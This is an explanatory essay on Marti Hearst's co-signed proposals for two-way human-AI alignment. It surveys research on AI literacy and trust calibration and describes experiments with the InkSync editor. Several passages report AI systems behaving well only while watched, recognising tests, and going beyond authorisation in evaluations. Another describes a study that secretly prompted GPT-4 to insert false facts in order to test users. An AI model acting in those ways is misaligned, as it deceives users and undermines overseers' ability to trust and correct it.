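# Marti Hearst's view that AI alignment must include humans adapting to AI

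## What Hearst has signed and said

Marti Hearst is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on search interfaces, computational linguistics (the analysis of human language by computer) and software that helps people read and write. Hearst wrote the first academic book on search interfaces and is a former president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society for language technology, according to *Marti Hearst*, a guest profile by the podcast TWIML AI. Hearst's research group helped develop faceted navigation, which lets people narrow a list by several attributes, such as the size, colour and price of shoes.

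In 2025 Hearst co-signed two proposals about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. The signatories argue that alignment should include people adjusting to AI as well as developers adjusting AI to people. Because Hearst has expressed support for this view mainly in such jointly written texts, it matters who wrote what.

### Alignment in two directions

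Most alignment work changes the AI system. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model (a program that generates text), and developers then train the model to give more answers of the preferred kind. This is model-centred alignment, in which developers change the system but don't ask the raters, or the people who later use the model, to learn anything.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers study how people use computers and design systems to suit them. Some have joined AI researchers in arguing for bidirectional human-AI alignment, the view that alignment is a continuing process in which AI is adjusted to people and people adjust to AI. The second direction, called "aligning humans to AI", means helping people understand, critique, work with and adapt to AI, not making them adopt an AI's values.

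Suppose a patient asks a chatbot to put a hospital letter into plain words. In the first direction, the developer has to train the chatbot to keep the drug doses right and to flag anything unclear in the letter. In the second, the patient has to know that a fluent summary can leave out a warning, and has to check the doses against the letter. Whoever teaches the patient or designs the screen shares responsibility for the second direction.

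Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning behind the two-way view most plainly in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, a later text that Hearst did not sign. They start from feedback loops between people and AI systems. The idea is that people change how they work once they have an AI system, their new habits change what they ask of it and how they respond to it, and the system's behaviour shifts in turn. A model that suited its users at release may suit them less a year later. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment has to be continuous and has to include the people.

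The feedback loop alone does not justify that last step. It means developers cannot align a model once and stop, but they could respond by retraining it more often and ask nothing of users. To conclude that people need to adapt, one also has to hold that some errors will reach users whatever developers do, or that users should keep some influence over how the system behaves after release. Shen and colleagues lean towards the second, since they want people to "critically engage with, recalibrate, and evolve alongside AI systems".

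### The CHI proposal

The first document with Hearst's name on it is *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a six-page proposal for a special interest group (SIG) at CHI, a major HCI conference. A SIG is a session where attendees who share an interest meet to discuss it. In the proposal, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mostly treated alignment as an "AI-centered, static, and unidirectional process". Eleven people signed it, with Hearst last.

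The three adjectives are separate criticisms, and some are stronger than others. "AI-centered" means that the system is what researchers study and change, which seems right for most of the field. "Static" suggests that researchers fix a target once and train towards it. That is harder to defend, since developers collect fresh ratings and retrain their models. Researchers were also already working on pluralistic alignment, which deals with fitting AI to people whose values differ. In their 2026 text, Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop on that subject, along with others on human feedback and on representation alignment, but they complain that the voice of HCI has been "notably absent" from this work. "Unidirectional" is easier to defend than "static", because even if developers retrain a model every month on ratings from a very mixed group of people, the model is still the only party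 that anyone sets out to change.

The charge is also milder than the three adjectives alone suggest. Shen and colleagues write that research has "primarily" taken this form, which leaves room for exceptions. The abstract gives no count of studies to support this. Readers have to go to the literature review behind the proposals, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), for that. Hearst is not among its 24 authors.

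The organisers wanted to outline emerging areas of research on bidirectional alignment, propose goals and challenges for future work, and set up a shared platform where people from HCI, AI and the social sciences could work together. These were plans for a SIG discussion, and by signing them Hearst backed a research agenda and a diagnosis of what the field was missing. The abstract contains no experiment and no specific account of what people would do differently if they were better aligned to AI.

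In the 2026 text, which pitched a further workshop, the organisers, Shen and colleagues, reported that more than 100 people came and filled the room and that many who could not join asked for the materials. This is decent evidence that HCI researchers wanted to talk about the subject, but it doesn't show whether the charge is fair.

### The ICLR workshop

The second document presented the same idea to a machine learning audience. The workshop on bidirectional alignment at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) took place in the same week as CHI. Hearst was one of its 15 organisers. Ten of the eleven signatories of the CHI proposal were also organisers, so this was largely the same group with some machine learning researchers added.

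In the description of ICLR's 2025 workshop *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the organisers define alignment as an ongoing, reciprocal process "with both humans and AI systems adapting over time". Of the two descriptions, this one commits Hearst more directly to the view that people should adapt.

The programme that follows, however, is nearly all about changing the model. The organisers say the workshop "focuses on machine learning techniques", and they name reinforcement learning (training by reward), interactive learning and multi-task learning as ways of "enabling AI systems to evolve in response to real-world changes". They also list methods for specifying values, keeping people in the loop and adjusting models after their initial training, along with evaluation and the effects on society of keeping AI aligned across diverse populations. The description does not cover teaching people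 to judge AI output, and it ends with the stated goal that AI systems "remain aligned with human values".

So the workshop defined alignment as two-way, but its programme was mostly about adapting AI to humans. The venue may explain much of this, since people submit machine learning papers to a machine learning conference. Still, the imbalance means that the workshop description gives little support to any particular account of what people ought to learn.

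Shen and colleagues report that the workshop drew more than 100 submissions. ICLR's *Panel Discussion with Experts* (2025) lists four panellists: Richard Ngo, who has written on how advanced AI could come to pursue goals its makers did not intend; the survey methodologist Frauke Kreuter; the machine learning researcher Pavel Izmailov; and Tammy Masterson. Hearst was not on the panel. Four other organisers gave both the opening and closing remarks, according to ICLR's *Opening Remarks* (2025) and *Closing Remarks* (2025).

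### How much of this is Hearst's own view

Hearst's signature on a text with eleven authors shows that she was willing to endorse it, but not who wrote which sentence or how strongly each signatory felt about each claim. In computer science, the last author listed on a paper is often a senior researcher, but the last place in a list of co-organisers may mean very little.

Hearst joined after others had worked out the argument, and the idea looks more like Hua Shen's than hers. Shen, a computer scientist at NYU Shanghai, submitted the first version of *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* in June 2024, ten months before either event. Shen's biography in the 2026 text credits Shen with initiating the CHI SIG and the ICLR workshop.

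Hearst is also not among the eleven organisers of the follow-up, a three-hour workshop that Shen and colleagues planned for CHI 2026 in Barcelona. Only four of the eleven organisers of the 2025 SIG returned, so Hearst's absence is weak evidence of a change of mind. The 2026 text goes further into the human side than either of the 2025 descriptions, but what it adds cannot be treated as Hearst's position. The organisers ask which interfaces and explanations would let people steer and critique an AI system, and how people can keep their agency while working with one. They also ask how to measure bidirectional alignment, "both technically and socially". That is a rather basic question to have open two years into a research programme, and the organisers deserve credit for putting it on the agenda.

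Hearst's individual statements are older and say little about people adapting to AI. The most relevant source is an interview on the TWIML AI podcast, *Are LLMs Overhyped or Underappreciated?* (24 April 2023). The episode summary explicitly attributes one opinion to Hearst, scepticism about whether language models truly have cognition, compared with the nuance of the human brain. It presents the other subjects as topics of conversation, including the models' use in improving efficiency, their potential for spreading misinformation, and the need for specialised research to make sure that a model is safe and appropriate for a specific use.

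Hearst was talking about the models of spring 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The doubt about cognition was one language technology expert's view of those systems, and quoting it as a verdict on the models of 2026 would be a mistake. The point about specific uses is less dated because it does not depend on how capable the models are. A system that suggests code well may still give patients poor advice, and someone has to check each use. That seems to be work for researchers. The point fits with the view that users should learn where a tool fails, but Hearst could hold it without thinking that users need to adapt at all.

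An earlier essay, *eGaia* (Hearst, 2015), leans, if anything, toward technology adapting to people. Answering a question from the website Edge about machines that think, Hearst expected automation to become pervasive long before anyone built a stand-alone sentient brain, "if it ever is" built. The essay opens with a world where sensors are everywhere, anticipating people's needs and arranging to meet them. It predates today's language models by years, so it cannot count against what Hearst signed in 2025, but it shows that the two-way view was not simply a restatement of what Hearst had long been saying.

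Hearst's teaching comes closer to the 2025 proposals. In June 2024 Yang, Wu and Hearst (2024) gave a tutorial on human-AI interaction at a computational linguistics conference in Mexico City, where Hearst taught the first session, on design. The other two teachers, Diyi Yang and Sherry Wu, later signed the CHI proposal. Wu, Yang and Chang (2025) presented a second tutorial in Vienna in July 2025 and named Hearst as a collaborator. Hearst also co-wrote the published abstract, which describes current models as "excelling at certain tasks while struggling with others" and discusses how best to use AI given that unevenness. This is perhaps the best reason for the second direction in any text that Hearst has co-signed. Because the tool is not equally reliable at everything, users can't settle on one level of trust, and they need either to know which tasks it is good at or to have an interface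 that shows them.

Hearst's research with colleagues includes work on adapting machines to people and people to machines, although the papers predate the 2025 proposals and their abstracts do not call any of it alignment. *Keep It Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), with Hearst as last author, describes a model trained to rewrite news text in simpler language. People using the simplified text finished a comprehension task 18% faster on average, with no loss of accuracy. The model adapted the text to readers without teaching them anything new about AI. In *Towards augmenting crisis counselor training by improving message retrieval*, Demasi, Hearst and Recht (2019) worked on a chatbot that plays a person in crisis, so that trainee counsellors could practise without putting anyone at risk. They chose this over an automated counsellor, which they saw as replacing human empathy. The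 chatbot helps people improve at counselling, not at handling AI. Hearst later helped design InkSync, an editor in which writers check an AI's changes to their text, a skill much closer to the one that the 2025 proposals call for.

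## What aligning humans to AI asks of people

The two texts that Hearst signed in 2025 build on a literature review by Hua Shen and 23 co-authors. The review specifies what people would have to learn, which the two texts do not. Its latest version is *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It describes the human side of alignment as "cognitive, behavioral, and societal adaptation" to AI. Hearst is not an author, so the details are her collaborators' work and not necessarily her view.

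### How the reviewers built their framework

The reviewers began with 34,213 papers from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly from conferences on HCI, language technology and machine learning. They narrowed these to 2,136 with a keyword search of titles and abstracts, then to 411 by checking them against six research questions. Thirteen researchers marked the sentences that answered any of the questions and gave each a short label. Shen read all 411 papers, and twelve colleagues shared the second reading. After the team had turned the labels into a framework, two people reread each paper and recorded which parts of the framework it covered. They agreed 78% of the time, without correcting for chance agreement.

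In the reviewers' framework, aligning AI to humans involves asking which values people want AI to follow and how developers can build those values in. Aligning humans to AI involves asking how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI, and how people and societies change their behaviour in response to it.

### What people have to understand

The reviewers start with education for people without technical training. AI literacy means the skills they need to use, judge and question AI. The most widely cited definition, by Long and Magerko, covers 17 competencies, according to *From Understanding to Creation* (2026), a paper about a university course for students of all subjects. One of the 17 is identifying AI's strengths and weaknesses. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) describes a later list of 12 competencies for generative AI, including judging whether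 its output is factual.

That last skill probably matters most to someone reading a chatbot's answer, and a general course may not teach it. *From Understanding to Creation* warns that conceptual awareness, ethical reflection and supervised practice may leave students unable to "distinguish fluent outputs from correct ones". Asking people how AI-literate they are won't reliably show whether they have the skill, since Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, report a mismatch between self-reported and objective measures.

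An explanation of an AI decision might show a loan applicant that a bank's system refused the loan because of a short credit history. This helps the applicant understand that decision, and perhaps contest it, but it teaches little about where such systems tend to go wrong. The reviewers also want people to think critically about AI, which includes spotting errors and bias in its output, considering the ethics of using it at all, and auditing systems already in use.

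Finally, people have to revise their picture of the system, and their trust in it, as they gain experience with it. Trust calibration means matching how much one relies on an AI system to how reliable it is on the task at hand. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, distinguishes trust in a whole system from trust in its particular functions. A lawyer could reasonably let a tool summarise a contract and still check every case it cites. The paper also gives two rates for measuring reliance: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A user who accepts everything gets a perfect score on the first rate but catches no errors.

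Calibration can therefore mean trusting AI more as well as less. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams that could consult two AI systems, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to get help from correct AI advice, while AI advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. When one of the AIs gave the same wrong answer as a team, the teams failed to take up correct advice 64.5% of the time. Skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using AI, and some of the strong teams relied on it too little. Expertise in a subject may therefore not be enough, and people might need practice with the AI itself.

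Good calibration is meant to be one of the central human skills, but it is much less clear whether anyone knows how to produce it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The interventions had a weak record. The review classed their effect as positive in seven studies and negative in five, with no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the review has little evidence about how professionals adapt to a tool they use every day.

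### What people have to do differently

The second human question is about behaviour. The reviewers sort ways of working with AI by the role it plays. When AI is an assistant, people learn to state what they want, write better prompts and decide when to follow a recommendation. When it is a partner, they hand over whole parts of a job. AI can also act as a tutor, for instance in programming or public speaking.

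The reviewers then list AI's effects on individuals (decisions, creativity, privacy and authorship) and on society (misinformation, education, relationships and work). They also include society's response to AI, such as regulation and shifts in public acceptance.

To measure all this, researchers can compare people working with AI against similar people working alone, and record accuracy, speed, mental effort and satisfaction. For effects on society, they need large surveys or records of behaviour over long periods, which are slower and more expensive and make it harder to tell what AI caused.

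The reviewers' category of aligning humans to AI is very wide. It includes learning to write prompts, which takes effort from users, but also studies of how AI affects jobs, which require nothing of workers, and laws on AI, which may place demands mainly on developers. This grouping makes sense as a map of research on people and AI, but a paper can fall into the category without helping anyone adapt.

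### What the reviewers found missing

The reviewers' most useful finding is that many studies on understanding AI aimed to justify particular AI decisions, while few tried to teach the general skills people need to understand, use and critique AI. A user who learns why a system gave one answer still has to start again with the next answer or a different system.

They also found too little work on auditing AI for a range of ethical values, on its effects on society, and on working with AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The AI side had gaps as well. Researchers relied heavily on explicit feedback, such as ratings, and less on signals in people's ordinary behaviour. They tested models automatically far more often than with people.

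These gaps arise partly because the reviewers searched computing conferences and set aside most work on speech, physical robots and self-driving cars. Researchers first studied trust calibration among operators of automated machinery, and AI literacy has its roots in education. The review's label "under-investigated" therefore applies only to the conferences it covers. The finding about explanations is more reliable because the reviewers compared two kinds of study within the same pool.

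Schools have also started addressing the literacy gap since the reviewers stopped collecting papers. On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, presented a framework for teaching AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, according to the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. The framework will feed into an AI literacy assessment in PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The assessment would at least test what pupils can do instead of asking them how confident they feel, but it won't reach adults who left school years ago.

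For future work the reviewers set three challenges, running from the near term to the long term, each with a task for both directions:

- **Specification.** Developers have to build in values that differ between people and sometimes conflict. On the human side, designers need interfaces that draw out what people want in a particular situation, since a rating captures only part of it.
- **Co-evolution.** Developers have to update AI as people and societies change. People need ways to check its output, learn from it and use systems more capable than they are.
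- **Safeguarding.** Developers have to make the intermediate steps an AI takes towards a goal open to inspection and control. People need to be able to recognise a dangerous step and stop it.

The first of these requires very little of users and a lot of interface designers. The last requires the most. Others can also omit it when they summarize the idea. *Rationalize* (2026), a paper on using AI to make sense of data, includes a summary of bidirectional alignment in which design should support "mutual adaptation rather than simple control". The review, however, contains a good deal about control, including overrides and emergency intervention.

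### Changing the model or changing the user

Model-centred alignment, by contrast, adjusts the model, for example by training it on human ratings. Developers use raters' comparisons of answers to fit a reward model, a second program that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also describes a shorter method, in which developers train the main model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

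Training on human ratings changes the model. Developers and paid raters do the work, usually before release and again at each update, and everyone who uses the new model benefits. Human adaptation changes what users know and do, or the interface they use. It happens during use, and the work falls on users and on the teachers, employers and designers who support them. Each new user has to learn how to use the model, and may have to relearn when it changes.

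So model-centred alignment has a large advantage in scale, but its raters judge answers for people they have never met. A rater may prefer the smoother of two summaries without knowing which omission would matter to a particular patient. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on value alignment in which 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on aligning AI agents through interaction, makes the related criticism that alignment methods often reduce the human role to "labels, rankings, demonstrations, or evaluations". A user who knows her own case can supply the information the rater lacked, provided she notices that something is missing.

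In an invented example, a user has 100 questions to answer on topic A and 100 on topic B. Alone, she gets 70 right on each, while the AI gets 90 right on A but only 50 on B.

| What happens | Right on A | Right on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts every AI answer | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| She ignores the AI | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| She relies on the AI for A only | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| The developer raises the AI to 70 on B, and she accepts everything | 90 | 70 | 160 |

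Making her more or less trusting in general doesn't help. If she accepts a random half of the AI's answers on both topics, she can expect 80 right on A and 60 on B, which is 140 again. Any other fraction gives the same total, because every gain on A comes with an equal loss on B. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of telling lay users about a model's limits, makes the same point that people need to recognise when reliability is high or low, rather than trust the AI more or less on average.

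Relying on the AI only for A gains 20 answers, and so does improving the model. Improving the model is preferable if the developer can do it, since it helps every user. But a user of today's model can't wait for the next one, and she can adjust only if someone has tested the AI on each topic and told her the results. Developers and testers therefore have to do some of the work of human adaptation.

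A still more skilled user would judge each answer separately. If she and the AI make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right on about 97 of the A questions and 85 of the B questions, so she would get about 182 right if she could always pick the better answer. Nobody should expect to reach that maximum, but it shows that a user who knows only the AI's average on each topic gets less than half of the possible gain.

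What she learned can also go out of date. If the developer later raises the AI to 95 on topic B, accepting all its answers gives 185, while a user who still answers B herself stays at 160. This is the best argument for treating alignment as a continuing process, which *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) contrasts with fixed training objectives. It is also a drawback of relying on humans to adapt, because people have to keep unlearning habits that used to work.

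Unlike the example, many real decisions have no answer key. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter there, slips on wet ground and is hurt. Her trust in the answer was well placed, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about. She might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience.

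Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration suits problems whose options and outcomes are known in advance, and that researchers have applied it well beyond them. Without rejecting trust as a concern, they want AI to help people work out what they are deciding and how to decide it, as well as which option to take. Their criticism of calibration as a general goal is fair, but it hardly weakens the case for human adaptation. If anything, people have more to do, since they must also judge whether they put the right question to the AI.

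### When the AI is more capable than its user

Most of the collaboration studies in the review assumed that the AI was an assistant less capable than the person using it. The reviewers wrote in 2024 that AI still lagged behind humans in many tasks. By late 2026 a person using a leading model is often the less capable of the two, which raises the objection that she may not be able to tell whether an answer is right if she couldn't have produced it herself.

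An AI's superior ability alone doesn't necessarily stop people from judging when to rely on it. In the invented example, the user gains 20 answers on topic A without checking any of them, because she knows the AI's record. Checking work can also be much easier than doing it. A programmer can run code she couldn't have written and see whether it works. If an AI is better at everything in some field, a well-calibrated user rightly relies on it more.

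But building a track record requires someone who can check the answers, and a user's own experience is a poor substitute. If a tool has a 1% chance of failing on each use, independently each time, someone who uses it 50 times has a 61% chance of never seeing it fail. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "calibration debt". Good experiences increase users' reliance faster than the evidence warrants, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Better models could make this worse, since users would see fewer of the errors that would make them cautious.

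Systems that mislead people are a harder problem because their record may also be misleading. Hegemann and colleagues point out that users can't see an AI's internal objectives and can judge it only by the behaviour they observe. A system that behaves well only while someone is watching would gain undeserved trust, and an ordinary AI literacy course wouldn't help users detect the difference.

Developers take seriously the possibility that a model will mislead its users. One of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests, has a section on "misleading users". In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Users can hardly be expected to be more certain about a model from their conversations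 with it than a developer with full access to it.

OpenAI's documents from September 2026 show how hard it can be for users to calibrate their trust in AI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told users that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The company had tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they were authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. This was a success for model-centred alignment, and users could benefit without learning anything new. Yet OpenAI cautioned, in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within a week of publication, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It said readers should also consider the remaining failures, the limits of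 monitoring, and evidence that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Users who read both documents have good reason to trust Astra more than Sol, but they can't work out how much more.

The reviewers anticipated much of this objection, and their reply has two parts. The first is better validation. They propose interfaces where people can ask an AI to justify its answer step by step, tools that check whether its claims are true, and ways for groups to check output together. The step-by-step justification is the weakest protection because it comes from the same AI whose answer is being checked. The reviewers cite a study by Shen and Huang in which explanations that AI researchers had thought effective did not help people find a model's errors. A tool that compares an answer with an independent source, or runs a test on it, doesn't depend on the AI being honest about its reasons.

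The second part is human intervention. The reviewers want AI systems that people can halt or redirect, and methods for comparing a system's output with its internal activity, which they liken to a polygraph. They also call for realistic training exercises for the people in charge, dashboards that raise an alarm when something looks wrong, and automated monitors for systems too widespread for people to watch directly.

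These measures are sensible, but ordinary users couldn't learn to carry out most of them. Developers have to build the override and the monitor, and trained staff have to operate them. Human adaptation at this level depends on model-centred work, and much of it is a job for institutions. Weyl, Evans and White make a similar case in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* for "reverse alignment", which means redesigning institutions, skills and rules so that societies can use AI safely. They cite economists who argue that once AI makes text, images and code cheap to produce, people's capacity to validate the output becomes the scarce resource. On that view, asking every user to check everything would waste that capacity, and it would make more sense to have people check the claims that matter most and give them a source other than the AI to check against.

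## A tool Hearst helped build for checking AI edits

A writer has to notice that an AI has made a claim before she can check it against an independent source. Chatbots make this difficult. If she pastes in a draft and asks for a warmer tone, she usually gets back a whole new draft and has to compare the two versions herself. If the chatbot has also added a false date, she may miss it.

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, a text editor designed to deal with this problem. Hearst is the third of the five authors and the only one from outside Salesforce, a business software company. The team posted the paper in September 2023 and published it in 2024 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. The CHI proposal that Hearst signed cites both the paper and the Semantic Reader project on tools for reading research papers. InkSync is the most concrete example of Hearst's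 work on helping people question AI, though the paper doesn't present it as alignment work.

They began by surveying 64 office workers in the United States. Four in five used chatbots to edit documents. Most worked the chatbot's suggestions into their drafts by hand, while 17% said they copied the whole new version. About 60% said they checked new information with an outside tool such as a search engine, but the team later saw much less checking than that.

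### How the editor works

In InkSync, the language model returns a list of small edits instead of a new draft. InkSync underlines each edit and shows which words it would remove or add, and the writer accepts or dismisses it with a click. The writer can request edits by chatting with the model, commenting on a passage, or asking for several rewordings of a phrase. "Markers" also run in the background, each checking for one kind of problem, such as typos or an informal tone.

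The tool has three further checks for false facts, which the team calls warn, verify and audit. Suppose a travel agent writes that visitors to Kuala Lumpur can see the Petronas Towers, then asks the chat to make the sentence more exciting. The model suggests adding "the tallest buildings in the world", a title the towers lost in 2004. Her draft contained nothing about height, so the model labels the edit as new information and the editor shows a warning next to the accept and dismiss buttons.

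If she clicks "verify", the model writes a few search queries, perhaps "tallest building in the world", that each open in an ordinary search engine. She finds the mistake and dismisses the edit. If she is in a hurry and accepts the edit, the false phrase looks like the rest of her text. But the editor records every character that came from the AI. A colleague who opens the audit view sees the phrase highlighted in yellow, the colour for AI text that added information, and can run the same search and mark the claim as incorrect.

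The warning is clever because the model only has to check whether a claim was already in the draft, not whether it is true. When the researchers labelled 200 edits by hand, without seeing the model's labels, their labels matched the model's 97.5% of the time.

However, InkSync has gaps. The model labels its own edits, so if it labeled a false claim as a rewording, the writer would get no warning. Omissions are a bigger problem. An edit that deletes a safety warning adds no information, so it would probably not trigger an alert, and the audit view has no inserted text to highlight. The writer's only protection is to notice the deletion before accepting it. InkSync also doesn't catch the writer's own mistakes.

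### The first study: editing emails

In the first study, 55 people edited sales emails for an invented travel agency. An OpenAI outage disrupted three sessions, so the results cover 52 people. The model was GPT-4. Participants had to make each email professional and tailor it to a customer and a destination, such as a retired person with limited mobility going to Singapore. Each person did three five-minute tasks, using three of the editor's six versions in random order. None of the versions included the warn, verify or audit features.

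| Version of the editor | Language problems left per email | Tailored suggestions per email | Major factual errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 | 3 in 34 emails |
| Ordinary chat, with changes copied over by hand | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5 in 29 |
| Markers only | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1 in 32 |
| Comments and rewordings only | 12.0 | 5.1 | 5 in 32 |
| Chat with edits in the document | 11.6 | 5.5 | 5 in 30 |
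| All four components | 5.2 | 4.9 | 3 in 35 |

The markers cut language problems by almost half, and the versions that let people talk to the AI produced more tailored suggestions. Both differences were statistically significant. The version with all four components gave the best combination of the two, and participants liked it and the in-document chat most.

The comparison between the two chat versions is the fairest test of putting edits inside the document, and it provides weaker evidence for the idea. In-document edits did slightly better on both goals, but neither difference was significant. People edited faster with them, while ordinary chat was even slower than typing without AI. However, the team measured speed by how much the text had changed from the original, which increases whenever someone accepts a long suggestion, good or bad.

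Showing people each edit did not keep false facts out of their emails either. The researchers found five major errors in 29 emails written with ordinary chat and five in 30 written with in-document chat. All the versions with a conversational component together had 18 in 126 emails, compared with four in 66 for the other two versions. These counts are so small that the gap could be due to chance. The true counts may also be higher, because the researchers reviewed only errors that GPT-4 had listed first.

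People who worked without a conversational AI wrote fewer suggestions, but a larger share of theirs were ones that nobody else had made.

### The second study: catching planted errors

The team recruited 35 people from the same pool for the second study and gave them a chat that was wrong about half the time, using a hidden instruction to have GPT-4 include subtle factual errors in every other reply. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected Americans to know less well. Participants edited one email without the warn and verify features and one with them. They then audited an email that a participant had edited earlier.

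| | Without warn and verify | With warn and verify |
|---|---|---|
| False edits suggested per session | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| False edits accepted per session | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of false edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

With the warnings and searches, writers kept out 44% of false edits, nearly double the share without them and a statistically significant increase. The number of false edits accepted fell by about a quarter, but more than half still ended up in the emails. In their introduction, Laban and colleagues mistakenly describe the 44% as the reduction in false edits accepted.

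Time was probably a large part of the reason. A check took 44 seconds on average, and the chat suggested about six edits per session, so checking them all would have taken four and a half of the five minutes. Participants started 2.1 checks on average.

They liked the help, rating the warnings 4.0 for usefulness on a five-point scale and the suggested searches 4.3, though they were less sure that the searches were enough (3.8). They rated the accuracy of the system's information 3.2. Laban and colleagues took this to mean that people had noticed the errors, but a score just above neutral seems high for a system that was wrong half the time.

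The audit made the biggest difference. When writers had the warn and verify features and someone else then audited the email, writer and auditor together stopped or caught 73% of the false edits, about three times the share when writers had neither form of help. The auditors had an easier job, since they had five minutes, no email to write and an instruction to check every piece of AI text. An employer could also give a second person time to check, but a writer working alone could not.

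The researchers don't report varying the order of the two editing tasks, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or growing suspicion. The sessions and emails were short, and the participants were mostly US office workers. The study used GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the team raised its error rate on purpose, so the results don't show how often a current model adds false facts.

InkSync still shows more clearly than either 2025 proposal what human adaptation could involve. The software flags the new claim, suggests where to look and records which words came from the AI, and the writer decides what is true. She can judge one edit at a time without first calibrating her trust in the AI. This demand is easier to defend than telling users to be more careful, because the designers have taken on much of the effort. But she still has to stop and look, and no design in the study got people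 to do that every time.

### Later experiments on checking AI output

Researchers have since tested other ways to help people check AI output. Hearst co-authored none of the studies below, but Philippe Laban, InkSync's first author, worked on one.

InkSync sends writers to a search engine instead of asking the AI to defend its claim, and an Australian experiment suggests this was a good choice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were false. One group had the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an AI-written explanation of why the answer was right.

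Both shortcuts saved time. People with the paragraphs judged answers about as accurately as people with the full article, but those with AI explanations missed more errors. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Irons and colleagues also suggest that the full source may be better for complicated answers, where three paragraphs can leave out something important.

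Even real sources can reassure people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. InkSync's warning avoids some of this danger because it marks the claim as not yet verified.

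Making sources easier to inspect can get people to read them. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built that breaks a sentence of an AI answer into separate claims, shows excerpts from research papers for and against each one, and opens the paper at the right passage. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, revised one AI answer with this tool and another with existing tools for questioning and summarising papers. With the new tool, they opened 4.5 papers on average instead of 1.3 and typically spent 103 seconds on each visit to a paper instead of 57. Expert judges who didn't know which tool people had used preferred the revisions made with the new tool.

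The tool helped even though only about half of the excerpts in a sample were relevant to their claims. But nearly all the participants had taken a course in AI or language technology, the subject of the answers, so they knew enough to ignore an irrelevant excerpt, while a patient checking medical advice might not.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *PaperTrail* with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, with less encouraging results. Their interface matched the claims in an AI's answers to claims in the source papers. It also listed relevant claims that the answers had left out, which InkSync can't do. Participants edited AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, once with this interface and once with ordinary source citations.

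The new interface lowered participants' trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but it did not lead them to change more of the AI's text. On a measure where 1 means leaving the draft untouched, they scored 0.75 with the new interface and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than half mentioned the time limit, and some complained of slow responses and a cluttered screen. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

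The amount of editing is a crude measure of checking, since a person who checks a sentence and finds it correct has no reason to change it. One participant made no edits but asked questions to test the AI's answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues therefore show that making people warier need not make them rewrite more, but they don't show that the participants failed to check. The workload may also explain part of the contrast with Kambhamettu and colleagues, whose participants had to concentrate on a single paragraph, while the NASA staff had drafts of about 300 words and a suggested limit of 20 minutes for each.

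None of these experiments tested whether people get better at judging AI output. Laban and colleagues did not remove the warnings to see whether participants had learned to spot new claims for themselves, and participants used the verification tools for only a few minutes. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of 46 junior researchers, comes a little closer. It found higher critical-thinking scores when people discussed papers with AI agents than when they read without them. But the agents were meant to help people question the papers, and someone who learns to find the weak point in a paper's argument may still accept a chatbot's summary of the paper without checking it.

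## What adapting to AI does to people, and whether they should have to

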